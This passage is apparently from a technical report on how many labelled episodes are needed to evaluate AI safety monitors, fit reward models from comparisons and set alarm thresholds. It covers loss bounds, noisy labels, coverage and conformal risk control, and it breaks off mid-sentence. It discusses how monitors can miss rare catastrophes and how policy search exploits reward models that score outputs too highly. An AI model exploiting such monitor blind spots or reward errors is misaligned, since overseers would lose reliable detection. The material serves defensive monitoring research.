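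The loss in this example is at most 10,000. If a loss has no maximum, no number of episodes n is enough to estimate the expected loss to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, on every possible source. To meet this standard on a source where the loss is always 0, a method must give an estimate of at most ε after n zeros. Now take a second source, where the loss is M with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. If p is small enough, n zeros in a row still have a probability above δ, and the method then gives the same estimate. But the expected loss is pM, which is more than 2ε if M is large enough, so the estimate is off by more than ε. The same argument works for every n, with a smaller p and a larger M as n grows.

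This argument fails when the loss has a maximum of B, because M can't exceed B. For the second source, p must then be above 2ε/B, so about (B/(2ε)) ln(1/δ) episodes are likely to include at least one large loss. For B = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is about 30,000 episodes, and no method that works for every source with this range can use fewer. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much larger number, 738 million, because it depends only on the range and not on how rarely large losses occur.

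### What each way of bounding a loss gives up

The 0–1 loss has the smallest range, but it assigns the same loss to missing a catastrophe of severity 10,000 as to missing a rude reply.

Clipping replaces every loss above a chosen limit with the limit. If developers clip the catastrophe's loss at 10, its expected loss falls from 1 to 10/10,000, or 0.001, a bias of −0.999. This can lead them to choose the wrong monitor. Suppose monitor A catches every catastrophe and its false alarms add an average loss of 0.10 per episode, while monitor B misses every catastrophe and its false alarms add 0.05. The true expected losses are 0.10 for A and 1.05 for B. After clipping they are 0.10 and 0.051, so B looks better, and collecting more episodes would make developers more confident in the wrong choice.

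A higher limit reduces the bias but saves fewer episodes. To keep the bias below 0.25 in this example, developers would have to clip at 7,500 or more, which cuts Hoeffding's requirement by at most 44%. Clipping works better when losses above the limit make up little of the total. If the expected value of the squared loss is v, clipping at B removes at most v/(4B) from the expected loss. Developers can use this bound to choose a limit, but only if they can justify a value of v without relying on the episodes themselves, which may contain none of the largest losses.

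Averaging the loss over steps instead of summing it also narrows the range. If each step has a loss between 0 and 1, the total for 50 steps can reach 50, but the average can't exceed 1. When every episode has 50 steps, averaging only rescales the loss, so an error of 0.05 in the average is an error of 2.5 in the total. When lengths vary, averaging changes what developers are measuring. A disastrous step with a loss of 1 adds 0.2 to the average of a five-step episode but only 0.002 to that of a 500-step episode, so tuning on averages puts very little weight on each harmful step in a long episode.

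Log loss, the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the correct label, has no upper limit. Clipping predicted probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 keeps the loss to at most −ln 0.01, or about 4.61. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, developers then need about 15,600 episodes to measure one monitor's expected log loss, compared with 738 for its error rate. Lowering the floor to 0.0001 raises the maximum loss to 9.21 and the number of episodes to about 62,600. Limiting the range of a reward model's scores also caps its log loss, but it affects how much the model can learn from comparisons.

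The floor gives all predictions below it the same loss. If one episode in 1,000 is harmful, most episodes should have a predicted probability of harm far below 1%, but a floor of 0.01 doesn't distinguish a prediction of 0.1% from one of 1%. An episode whose correct label has a predicted probability below the floor also has no effect on the weights, because a small change in the prediction doesn't change the loss. Smoothing the loss avoids this second problem. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses −ln(u + a), where u is the predicted probability of the labelled class and a is a chosen positive constant. With a = 0.01, the maximum loss is again 4.61, but the loss keeps falling as u rises from 0.

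Developers can train with an unbounded loss and still get a guarantee for a bounded one. Zhu and colleagues point out that the reward in their compression bound can differ from the training objective. A team can likewise fit a probe with ordinary log loss and then measure its miss rate, which is bounded, on separate episodes. This is usually better than clipping the training loss to make a theorem apply.

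### Using the variance instead of the range

Bernstein's inequality takes account of how much the loss usually varies. If the variance is σ², it is enough to have

n ≥ (2σ²/ε² + 2B/(3ε)) ln(2/δ).

The range appears only in the second term, and it isn't squared. For a loss between 0 and B, the variance is at most B²/4, and at that value the first term alone equals Hoeffding's requirement. Bernstein's inequality requires fewer episodes than Hoeffding's whenever σ² is below B²/4 − Bε/3. An error rate of about 1% has a variance of 0.0099, so measuring it to within one percentage point takes 977 episodes with Bernstein's inequality, compared with 18,445 with Hoeffding's.

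Some methods don't need a maximum loss if developers know a finite upper limit for the variance. Chebyshev's inequality shows that the ordinary average is accurate enough with σ²/(δε²) episodes. But this number grows with 1/δ, so high confidence takes many episodes. The median-of-means estimator needs fewer when δ is small. Developers divide the episodes into k equal groups, average the losses in each group and take the median of the k averages. With 4σ²/ε² episodes in a group, its average is off by more than ε with probability at most a quarter. The median can be that far off only if at least half the group averages are, which has a probability of at most e^(−k/8). So k = 8 ln(1/δ) groups, rounded up, are enough, and n grows with ln(1/δ) instead of 1/δ.

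The table applies these methods to the catastrophe, which has a variance of 9,999, with ε = 0.5.

| Method | What developers must know | Episodes, δ = 0.05 | Episodes, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Range | 738 million | 1.5 billion |
| Bernstein | Range and variance | 344,000 | 709,000 |
| Chebyshev | Variance | 800,000 | 40 million |
| Median of means | Variance | 3.8 million | 9.0 million |

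Bernstein's inequality requires the fewest episodes here because the range is known and the variance is small relative to that range. Without a known range, Chebyshev's inequality requires fewer episodes than this version of median of means unless δ is below about 0.6%.

Developers rarely know the variance of the loss from a rare, severe failure. If 1,000 episodes contain no catastrophe, the measured variance and average loss are both 0, which is misleading. A version of Bernstein's inequality for measured variances allows for this by adding a term that depends on B/n, the largest possible loss divided by the number of episodes. After 1,000 episodes without any loss, it gives an upper limit of 86 on the expected loss at 95% confidence. Since the loss in this example can only be 0 or 10,000, an exact calculation lowers the limit to about 30.

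Median of means can also miss rare catastrophes. If developers split 1,000 episodes into ten groups, the median of the group means stays at 0 unless about half the groups contain a catastrophe. The estimator is accurate with enough data because a few extreme groups have little effect on it, but in a small log of a dangerous system those groups may matter most.

Some losses have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) proves bounds for whole families of settings when the expected value of the loss raised to some power α above 1 has a known upper limit. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) tightens later bounds of this kind. When α is below 2, the typical error of an average over n episodes shrinks more slowly, in the worst case like n^(−(1 − 1/α)). With α = 1.5, halving the error then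 takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite. The assumption about α has to come from knowledge of the system, because every power of the loss has a finite average in any finite log.

### The same problem in contract design

Economists have a formal version of the catastrophe problem. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024) consider a client who can't see how hard a contractor works and so sets a payment for each possible outcome. Contractors differ in their cost of effort and in the results their effort produces. The client uses a sample of past contractors to look for payments that maximise expected profit on new ones.

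If each payment lies between 0 and 1, a sample of order (1/ε²)(m + ln(1/δ)) is enough and nearly necessary, apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the number of outcomes. Without a limit on payments, the pseudo-dimension, which measures the flexibility of the family, is of the same order, but Dütting and colleagues prove that no finite sample guarantees a profit within ε of the best for any ε below 1/4. The guarantee fails because of the range of possible payments. The usual bound multiplies the pseudo-dimension by (H/ε)², where H is the largest possible profit or loss, and H is infinite when payments have no limit.

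Their proof uses a common type of contractor whose hard work occasionally produces an outcome that never occurs without it. Suppose this outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the contractor works hard, a successful project is worth 1 and ε is 0.05. To come within ε of the best possible profit, the client has to pay at least 2,000 for that outcome, which costs only 0.2 per contractor on average. Now suppose 0.3% of contractors belong to another type that always produces this outcome and nothing of value. A sample of 1,000 contractors has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. If that happens, the client offers the large payment and the unseen contractors collect it every time, which costs about 6 per contractor, averaged over all contractors. The proof covers larger samples by using a rarer second type and a larger payment.

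In both contract design and monitoring, a case too rare to appear in the sample can cause a larger loss than all the others together. But the client in the contract model chooses the payments and can cap them. In this example, a cap of 1 removes the danger and lowers the best profit from the common type from about 0.75 to 0.5. When developers cap the loss in their formula, they don't limit the harm from a missed attack. To do that, they would have to restrict the monitored system, for example by limiting how much money it can transfer in one episode. Each sample in the contract model also provides more information, since it includes a contractor's costs and outcome probabilities for every possible action, while a monitoring episode usually shows only what happened that time.

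### When some labels are wrong

Bounded losses can also help when labellers make mistakes. Suppose each label has the same probability η of being wrong, with η below a half, whatever the episode. A monitor whose true error rate is R then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η)R.

Diochnos uses this formula to show that noise doesn't change the order of the candidates in expectation. With 20% of labels wrong, monitors with error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with the labels 23% and 26% of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3. Detecting a smaller gap takes more data, so the sample-size bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 2.8 at 20% noise and 25 at 40%.

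Random labeling errors distort a monitor's measured miss rate more when harm is rare. If 10 of 10,000 episodes are harmful and 1% of labels are wrong, about 110 episodes are labeled "harmful", and about 100 of those are harmless. A perfect monitor would not flag those 100, so it would appear to miss about 91% of harmful episodes. Monitors would still rank in the same order by overall error rate, but the measured miss rate would be useless as an estimate of how many harmful episodes they miss.

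Random label errors don't change how monitors rank under the 0–1 loss because the loss on a label and the loss on its opposite always add up to 1. A loss is called symmetric if this sum is constant, and random label errors then only shrink and shift its expected value. Log loss isn't symmetric. Its sum grows as predictions become more confident, so noisy labels can make a good, confident monitor look worse than a hesitant one. Wang and colleagues give one reason why bounded losses resist noise better, which is that a bound limits how far the sum can vary. However, a linear loss can be symmetric without being bounded.

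*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to reward models. Judges may make more mistakes in one direction, for example by favouring whichever answer came first. But swapping the two answers in a pair also reverses the label, and for a model that scores each answer separately, the swap changes nothing else. Unequal error rates therefore have the same effect on expected loss as their average. If judges wrongly reject the first answer 10% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, the effect is the same as 20% random errors.

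They tested this on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with larger digits earning higher rewards. They drew the original labels from the Bradley–Terry model, reversed a share of them at random and measured how often each trained model picked the larger digit in 1,000 test pairs. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in percent.

| Loss | Bounded | Symmetric | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
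|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (log loss) | No | No | 89.8 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | No | No | 89.4 | 81.2 | 74.5 | 66.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged (straight line) | No | Yes | 77.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | Yes | Yes | 92.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 | 82.2 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | Yes | 91.2 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 68.8 |

With 30% of labels reversed, the two bounded losses scored about 15 points higher than log loss. They also scored higher with no labels reversed, probably because the Bradley–Terry labels were already noisy. Under that model, a score of 3 beats a score of 4 about 27% of the time. The poor results for the straight-line loss suggest that symmetry alone is not enough.

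The advantage was smaller on language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, using a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Another language model judged the answers. Training with the sigmoid loss gave a win rate 1.3 to 5.8 points higher than training with log loss across the datasets and noise levels. This is fair evidence that a bounded loss can help when labels are noisy, but it comes from one small model and randomly reversed labels. Real judges make more mistakes when two answers are similar, and the theory doesn't cover this. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it can't show how many comparisons a bounded loss saves. Symmetric losses recover only the order of rewards, not their sizes, which is a problem for anyone who wants to set a cut-off on a reward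 or weigh it against a penalty.

Bounded losses can also be harder to train with. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, note that mean absolute error, a symmetric loss proportional to 1 − u, tolerates noise but is difficult to optimise. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024) cites earlier work in which mean absolute error learned more slowly than log loss. The slopes of the losses explain much of this. If a reward model scores the preferred answer 5 points below the other, the slope is 0.993 for log loss and 0.0066 for the sigmoid loss, so the pair has about 150 times less influence on training under the sigmoid loss. This helps if the label is wrong, but it makes the model slow to correct a serious mistake if the label is right.

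The smoothed log loss of Wang and colleagues allows a compromise. They prove that a loss of this kind tolerates noise fully if its steepest slope is no more than a certain multiple of its shallowest. For two classes with a fraction η of labels wrong, that multiple is (1 − η)/η. With 20% of labels wrong it is 4, and −ln(u + a) meets the condition if a is at least 1/3. Setting a = 0.01 keeps the loss finite but tolerates only about 1% of wrong labels. Raising a, however, distorts predictions. At a = 1/3, the loss is lowest when the monitor predicts harm with certainty for any kind of episode that labellers call harmful at least 80% of the time, so its scores are no longer probabilities. Wang and colleagues also found that limiting the slopes too tightly made it harder for networks to fit the data, and they recommend a moderate limit.

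A large network can eventually memorise wrong labels even when the loss is bounded. Hu and Ma trained image classifiers with two losses designed to resist noise. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but in several noisy settings it later levelled off or fell. One of the losses was generalised cross-entropy, (1 − u^q)/q, where q is between 0 and 1. It never exceeds 1/q, but its slope grows without limit as u approaches 0, so examples with wrong labels can still strongly influence training.

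For safety monitors, the main concern is that correctly labelled harmful episodes can look like labelling errors early in training. When harm is rare, a monitor soon learns to give almost every episode a low score, so the few harmful ones have very high losses. A loss that gives less weight to such episodes could slow learning about the harm the monitor is meant to catch. Checking the labels avoids this trade-off where harm is rare enough. In the log with 1% wrong labels, somebody could remove nearly all the false ones by rereading only the 110 or so episodes marked harmful.

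## Bounds on how many comparisons a reward model needs

Reward models usually learn from comparisons by minimising log loss, which is unbounded, so sample sizes derived for bounded losses don't apply directly. Theorists get finite sample sizes by bounding the rewards and assuming that judges choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The number of comparisons needed then depends heavily on how much the outputs' rewards differ.

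### Fitting a linear reward

The simplest reward model represents each output as d numbers, called features, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. For a language model, the features can be the network's final internal state, often several thousand numbers. Maximum-likelihood fitting finds the weights that make the judges' choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average log loss.

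Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the fitted weights. They assume that every list of features has a length of at most L and the list of weights has a length of at most B, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. Rewards then lie between −LB and LB. With n independent comparisons, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

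√(G + λW) ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Here G is the squared error in the reward gap between two outputs, averaged over the pairs that judges compared, and W is the squared length of the error in the weights. The constant C is unspecified in the theorem.

Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes relatively few more, because it adds only 3.9 to a sum that already includes the number of features, d.

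The regularisation λ handles features on which the two outputs in a pair never differ. The weight of such a feature has no effect on the predicted choices, so G does not measure errors in it. The term λW includes these errors, and λB² on the other side allows for them. If the comparisons vary in every direction, λ can be 0. Otherwise, Zhu and colleagues suggest making λ proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which keeps the bound shrinking at the same rate.

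The curvature constant γ is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better output wins. It measures how sharply log loss bends as the predicted gap between two rewards changes. When the loss bends very little, very different gaps fit the judges' choices almost equally well. Two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by up to 2LB, so γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). The published theorem has LB in these exponents, but its proof uses 2LB.

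### Why lopsided comparisons reveal little

One comparison carries Fisher information p(1 − p) about the reward gap, so after m comparisons of the same pair, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of about 1/√(m p(1 − p)).

| Reward gap | Better output wins | p(1 − p) | Comparisons for a standard deviation of 0.1 | 1/γ² if this is the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 | 16 |
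| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million | 485 million |

At a gap of 10, the worse output wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Developers should therefore expect the better output to win a thousand comparisons in a row at a gap of 10, and also at a gap of 12 or 100. They can tell these gaps apart only by how often the worse output wins, which at a gap of 10 is about 100 times in 2.2 million comparisons. For large gaps, 1/(p(1 − p)) is close to e raised to the gap, so each extra point of reward multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7.

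The bound contains 1/γ², the square of this factor, because the proof allows the noise in every choice to be as large as 1, even when the choice is almost certain. Standard large-sample theory gives 1/γ instead, which still grows exponentially. For 4,096 features and pairs with nearly equal rewards, the standard theory gives about 65,500 comparisons for a typical gap error of 0.5. If every pair had a gap of 5, the number would be about 2.5 million.

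A large gap between two outputs is hard to measure, even though it is easy to tell which output is better. At a gap of 5, a single comparison gives the right order 99.3% of the time, whereas at a gap of 0.1, it takes about 1,080 comparisons for the majority to be right 95% of the time. The exponential factor is a problem when developers rank two outputs by comparing each with a third.

Suppose answers A and B have rewards 10 and 8 points above that of a poor reference answer. If judges compare each with the reference 15,000 times, A loses 0.7 times on average and B loses 5 times. Ranking the answer with fewer losses higher gives the right order about 96% of the time, but this takes 30,000 comparisons. If judges compare A with B directly, A wins 88% of the time, and the majority of three comparisons is also right about 96% of the time.

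Pairs with nearly equal rewards are therefore usually the most informative, as long as the two answers have different features. Comparing two identical answers gives no information about the weights, even though their reward gap is 0.

Ranking several answers produces many pairs but fewer independent ones. A judge who ranks nine answers to one prompt provides 36 pairs, and developers can fit a reward model to all of them. In Zhu and colleagues' bound for this method, however, n is the number of rankings, not pairs. The bound assumes the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by having the judge pick the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. Under this model, pairs with no answer in common are independent, but nine answers can form at most four such pairs. Zhu and colleagues also show that, in large samples, fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives estimates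 with lower variance than splitting it into pairs.

### Removing the exponential factor

When judges compare whole episodes, the rewards from each step add up, so the largest possible gap between two episodes grows with their length. If an agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each of 50 steps, two episodes can differ by 50 points, and 1/(p(1 − p)) is then about 5 × 10²¹.

In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) reduce this factor by asking judges to compare two actions at the same step, based on how well things could go if the agent acted perfectly afterward. The exponential factor then depends only on the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause. If that loss is at most 2 points in the 50-step example, 1/(p(1 − p)) is at most about 9.5. The number of labels needed per step is of order κ²d²/ε², where κ is the maximum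 of 1/(p(1 − p)) and ε is the acceptable shortfall in expected reward. This rate omits factors for the episode's length and the sizes of the features and weights.

This method assumes that the value lost by each action is a linear function of known features. It also requires judges to know what perfect behaviour would look like after either action, which they may not. Safety work is often concerned with actions that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a database. The saving largely disappears when one of the two actions is of this kind, because perfect behaviour afterwards can't recover the loss.

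*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential factor for online training, in which a language model keeps generating answers for judges to compare. Many earlier methods compared the current model's answers with those of the original model. As the current model improves, it wins nearly every comparison, even with answers that are far from the best.

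The algorithm trains the model against a fixed opponent for a while, with a bonus for answers that might beat the opponent often, and then makes the trained model the next opponent. Even a weak opponent is useful at first. If the best answers beat it almost every time, a model with nearly the same win rate must win clearly more than half its comparisons, so its answers must be better than the opponent's by at least some fixed amount. After about R_max rounds, where R_max is the width of the reward range, the opponent is good enough that the model's answers are rarely much better. When the rewards of an answer and the opponent's answer differ by at most 1, the answer's shortfall in reward from the best answer is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win probability, with no exponential factor.

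The total number of comparisons is of order

d R_max⁷ ln(M/δ)/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, where M is the number of candidate reward functions. The true reward must be one of the candidates, and the best policy can't be too far from the original model. The main theorem also assumes that the probability of each preference is linear in d known features, so its d is not the number of features in a linear reward. An extension covers more general preferences.

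The seventh power is still large, giving a factor of 10 million when R_max = 10, compared with 485 million for 1/γ² and 22,000 for the 1/γ of large-sample theory. These factors come from different problems with different constants, so comparing them doesn't show which method needs fewer labels. Chen and colleagues' result is valuable mainly because it shows that exponential growth is avoidable, which earlier researchers had doubted.

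One of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for several rounds, with a reward model standing in for human judges. After the third round, the trained model beat the original 91.2% of the time when both answers in each pair came from the latest model, and 89.4% of the time when one answer came from the original. The difference is small, and the experiment doesn't measure how many more labels either method needs as the reward range grows.

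### Which outputs the comparisons must cover

A reward model can be accurate on the pairs that judges compared and still give a badly wrong score to another output. This matters because training a policy, the part of a system that chooses outputs, means searching for high-scoring outputs, and the search can find ones that the reward model scores too highly.

Zhu and colleagues show this with four possible answers to one prompt. The true weights are −1 for feature 1 and 0.1 for feature 2. Feature 3 is 0 for every answer.

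| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Judges compare answers 1 and 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and answers 2 and 3 in the remaining one. Answer 2 is worse than answer 3, but under Bradley–Terry it wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it wins, maximum-likelihood fitting gives feature 1 a positive weight. Answer 1 has the same features as answer 4 plus feature 1, so it gets a higher score than answer 4, even though answer 4 is the best. A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer then chooses answer 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 point of reward.

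The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, however large n is. Zhu and colleagues' theorem states a looser lower bound of 0.1. More comparisons of answers 1 and 2 don't help, because both answers have feature 1. The average error G barely reflects the problem, because only one of the n pairs in the average tests that feature.

A pessimistic policy avoids this failure. It is the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across all sets of weights that are reasonably consistent with the comparisons. With answer 3 as the reference point, the uncertainty about answer 4 depends only on feature 2 and shrinks like 1/√n. The uncertainty about answers 1 and 2 never shrinks, because it depends on one comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss falls to zero at a rate of 1/√n. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, its loss fell while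 the ordinary policy's did not.

Their general guarantee multiplies the error bound by a coverage factor,

‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖,

where φ* is the average list of features produced by the best policy, v is a reference list and I is the identity matrix. The matrix Σ records how much the compared pairs differed in each direction. The factor is large if the best outputs differ from the reference in ways that few comparisons tested, and doubling it quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Developers don't have to cover every possible output. They need to cover the outputs of the best policy, or of any other policy that they would be content to match. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given coverage factor, no method can improve on the pessimistic one's dependence on d and n by more than a constant.

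Developers can't run this exact algorithm on a neural network. Instead, they often penalize the model for moving too far from its original version, whose outputs the comparisons usually cover. OpenAI used such a penalty for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human rankings, and Zhu and colleagues say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for it.

Coverage can also guide data collection. Zhan and colleagues' method repeatedly looks for two policies whose outputs differ in the directions that the planned comparisons cover least. It then runs these policies and sends all the resulting pairs to human judges in one batch. The number of labels it needs depends on the reward's features, regardless of how many situations the agent might meet. However, the method first needs a fairly accurate model of how the environment responds to the agent, and learning that model may take many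 unlabelled episodes.

### Asking a judge only when the reward is uncertain

Reinforcement learning often uses far more episodes than people could label. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) show in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the number of human comparisons doesn't have to grow with the number of episodes. They put an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learner, which expects a numerical reward, and a judge who only makes comparisons.

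The interface keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit the judge's past answers. When the learner requests the reward of an episode, the interface checks how much the candidates differ on the reward gap between that episode and a fixed reference episode. If they differ little, it returns one candidate's value without querying the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares the two episodes m times. The interface then converts the share of wins into a reward gap and removes candidates that fit the accumulated answers badly.

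For a linear reward with d features, candidate rewards can disagree substantially on only about d episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, before the answers resolve the disagreement. Each of these episodes needs on the order of d/(α²g²) comparisons, so the total is on the order of d²/(α²g²). Here g is the largest reward error the learner can tolerate while still coming within ε of the best policy, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that relates reward gaps to choices. The formula does not include the number of episodes the learner uses.

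The bound on comparisons can still be larger than the bound on episodes. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a judge compares single actions in an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The learner needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, and the judge makes on the order of H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons. With 1,000 state-action pairs, 50 steps and the largest possible α of 1/4, the bound on comparisons is 320 times the bound on episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

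The exponential factor also remains, because under Bradley–Terry the slope of the curve is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the win probability p approaches 1. Wang and colleagues' choice of reference makes this worse in practice. They take the reference episode from random behaviour and keep it throughout, so a skilled learner's episodes will beat it almost every time. Chen and colleagues replace this kind of weak opponent as training goes on.

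The m repeated comparisons must also be independent. A person who sees the same two episodes 100 times will probably give the same answer every time, so developers would need many different judges. Wang and colleagues similarly doubt that one person would rank several copies of the same pair independently.

### When the assumptions fail

The linear bounds assume fixed features, but developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards by limiting how quickly the reward's slope can change as the weights change. This extension adds an error term that doesn't shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it. Developers can keep the features fixed by training only the last layer, but the true reward then has to be a weighted sum of the features the frozen layers compute.

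If no linear reward matches the true one, more comparisons can't fully correct the error. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case. The policy's shortfall includes a term of order √(d/n), which shrinks with more comparisons. It also includes a term proportional to the mismatch between the best linear reward and the true one, which remains however many comparisons are collected, and another term from the penalty for moving away from the original model. Rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so the largest gap between two rewards is 1, and the factor exponential in that gap is only a modest constant.

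They find that direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, can avoid the lasting error if developers reduce the penalty appropriately as n grows. This result assumes finite sets of prompts and answers and a simple family of policies, so it doesn't show that the method is safer for large networks.

Limiting the size of the rewards involves a similar trade-off. A smaller B increases γ and reduces the number of comparisons in the bound. But if the true weights have a norm greater than B, the model can't represent the true reward.

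Judges' choices may also not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a judge picks the wrong answer through inattention 5% of the time, even when one answer is vastly better. The better answer then wins 95% of comparisons, and fitting Bradley–Terry gives a reward gap of 2.9, whether the true gap is 10 or 1,000. The resulting reward model could greatly understate how much worse a disastrous output is than a mediocre one.

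Disagreement between judges has a related effect. If 70% of judges put answer A 5 points above B and the other 30% put it 5 points below, A wins about 70% of comparisons. The fitted gap is then 0.83 points, and although more comparisons make this estimate more precise, it still doesn't match any judge's view.

With three answers, disagreement among judges can produce a cycle. If a third of judges rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a two-thirds majority. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. By symmetry, Bradley–Terry gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, even with unlimited data.

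For preferences like these, Wang and colleagues aim for a "von Neumann winner", a possibly randomized policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. In the cycle, this policy picks each answer a third of the time. A von Neumann winner always exists, and when preferences depend only on how episodes end, two copies of a suitable reinforcement learner can find it by playing against each other. But this method needs a new comparison for every pair of episodes, so the number of human labels again grows with the amount of training.

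Even a perfectly consistent judge can leave the best policy unknown. If the judge always prefers A to B and B to C, the choices show the order of the rewards but not their spacing. A developer then can't tell whether a policy that always produces B is better than one that produces A half the time and C the other half. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the spacing from how often judges choose the worse output, so the estimates are only as reliable as the model's assumption about those mistakes. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can also remain unknown when judges make mistakes, if developers don't know how the mistakes depend on the reward gap.

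## How many labelled episodes it takes to set an alarm threshold

Developers who already have a scorer still need a threshold, the suspicion score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Measuring the false alarm rate at every threshold to within 1 percentage point takes 18,445 harmless episodes. A developer who wants at most 1% of harmless episodes to set off an alarm needs far fewer, because they only have to show that the rate is below the limit. The minimum is 99 or 299 episodes, depending on the kind of guarantee.

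### A guarantee that holds on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for setting a threshold from n calibration episodes. To limit false alarms, all n must be harmless. For each possible threshold, R̂ is the share of them that would set off an alarm. With a target rate of ε, developers choose the lowest threshold for which

(n/(n+1))·R̂ + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε.

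If k of the n harmless episodes set off an alarm, the left side of the formula is (k + 1)/(n + 1). Even with no false alarms, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so the rule needs at least 99 harmless episodes for ε = 0.01 and 999 for ε = 0.001. With fewer, no threshold satisfies the formula, and the rule defaults to never raising an alarm.

The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the next episode. Suppose a developer has 999 harmless episodes and a target of 1%. Under the formula, nine of these may set off false alarms, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A new harmless episode sets off an alarm only if its score is among the ten highest of all 1,000. If no scores are tied and the new episode comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1%. Statisticians call episodes exchangeable when every order is equally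 likely, and old and new episodes may stop being exchangeable after deployment.

The same argument works for any loss with a maximum of B, if B/(n + 1) replaces 1/(n + 1). The loss must have a maximum because developers don't know the next episode's loss in advance, so the rule uses B in its place. The minimum number of episodes is then B/ε − 1. For a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000 and a target of 0.5 per episode, the minimum is 19,999 episodes. With exactly that many, the chosen threshold must produce no loss in any of them.

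The loss must also be monotone, so that a more cautious threshold never increases it. The number of false alarms is monotone in this sense, because raising the threshold can only remove them. A loss that combines false alarms and misses isn't monotone, because raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity the expected loss can be close to its upper bound B, whatever the target. They suggest replacing an episode's loss at each threshold with its largest loss at any more cautious threshold. But if a higher threshold counts as more cautious, this treats every harmful episode as missed, so it doesn't help with a combined loss.

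When no scores are tied, the average false-alarm rate is at most 1/(n + 1) below the target, so with 999 episodes and a 1% target it is between 0.9% and 1%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid rule of this kind, but the possible gain here is small when n is large.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee covers an average over calibration sets as well as over new episodes. A developer has only one calibration set, and the threshold it gives may have a false alarm rate above that average. With 99 harmless episodes, the threshold is the highest of their scores. Across many such sets, the true false alarm rate averages 1%, but it is above 1% for 37% of sets and above 3% for 5%. With 999 episodes, it is above 1% for about 46% of sets but above 2% for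 only about 0.5%. Extra episodes make the rate more predictable but don't lower its average.

### A guarantee for the calibration set at hand

A stronger guarantee limits the probability that the calibration set leads to a bad threshold. As with a verifier that has a perfect record, a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above ε has a probability below (1 − ε)^n of raising no false alarms on n independent harmless episodes. This is at most δ when

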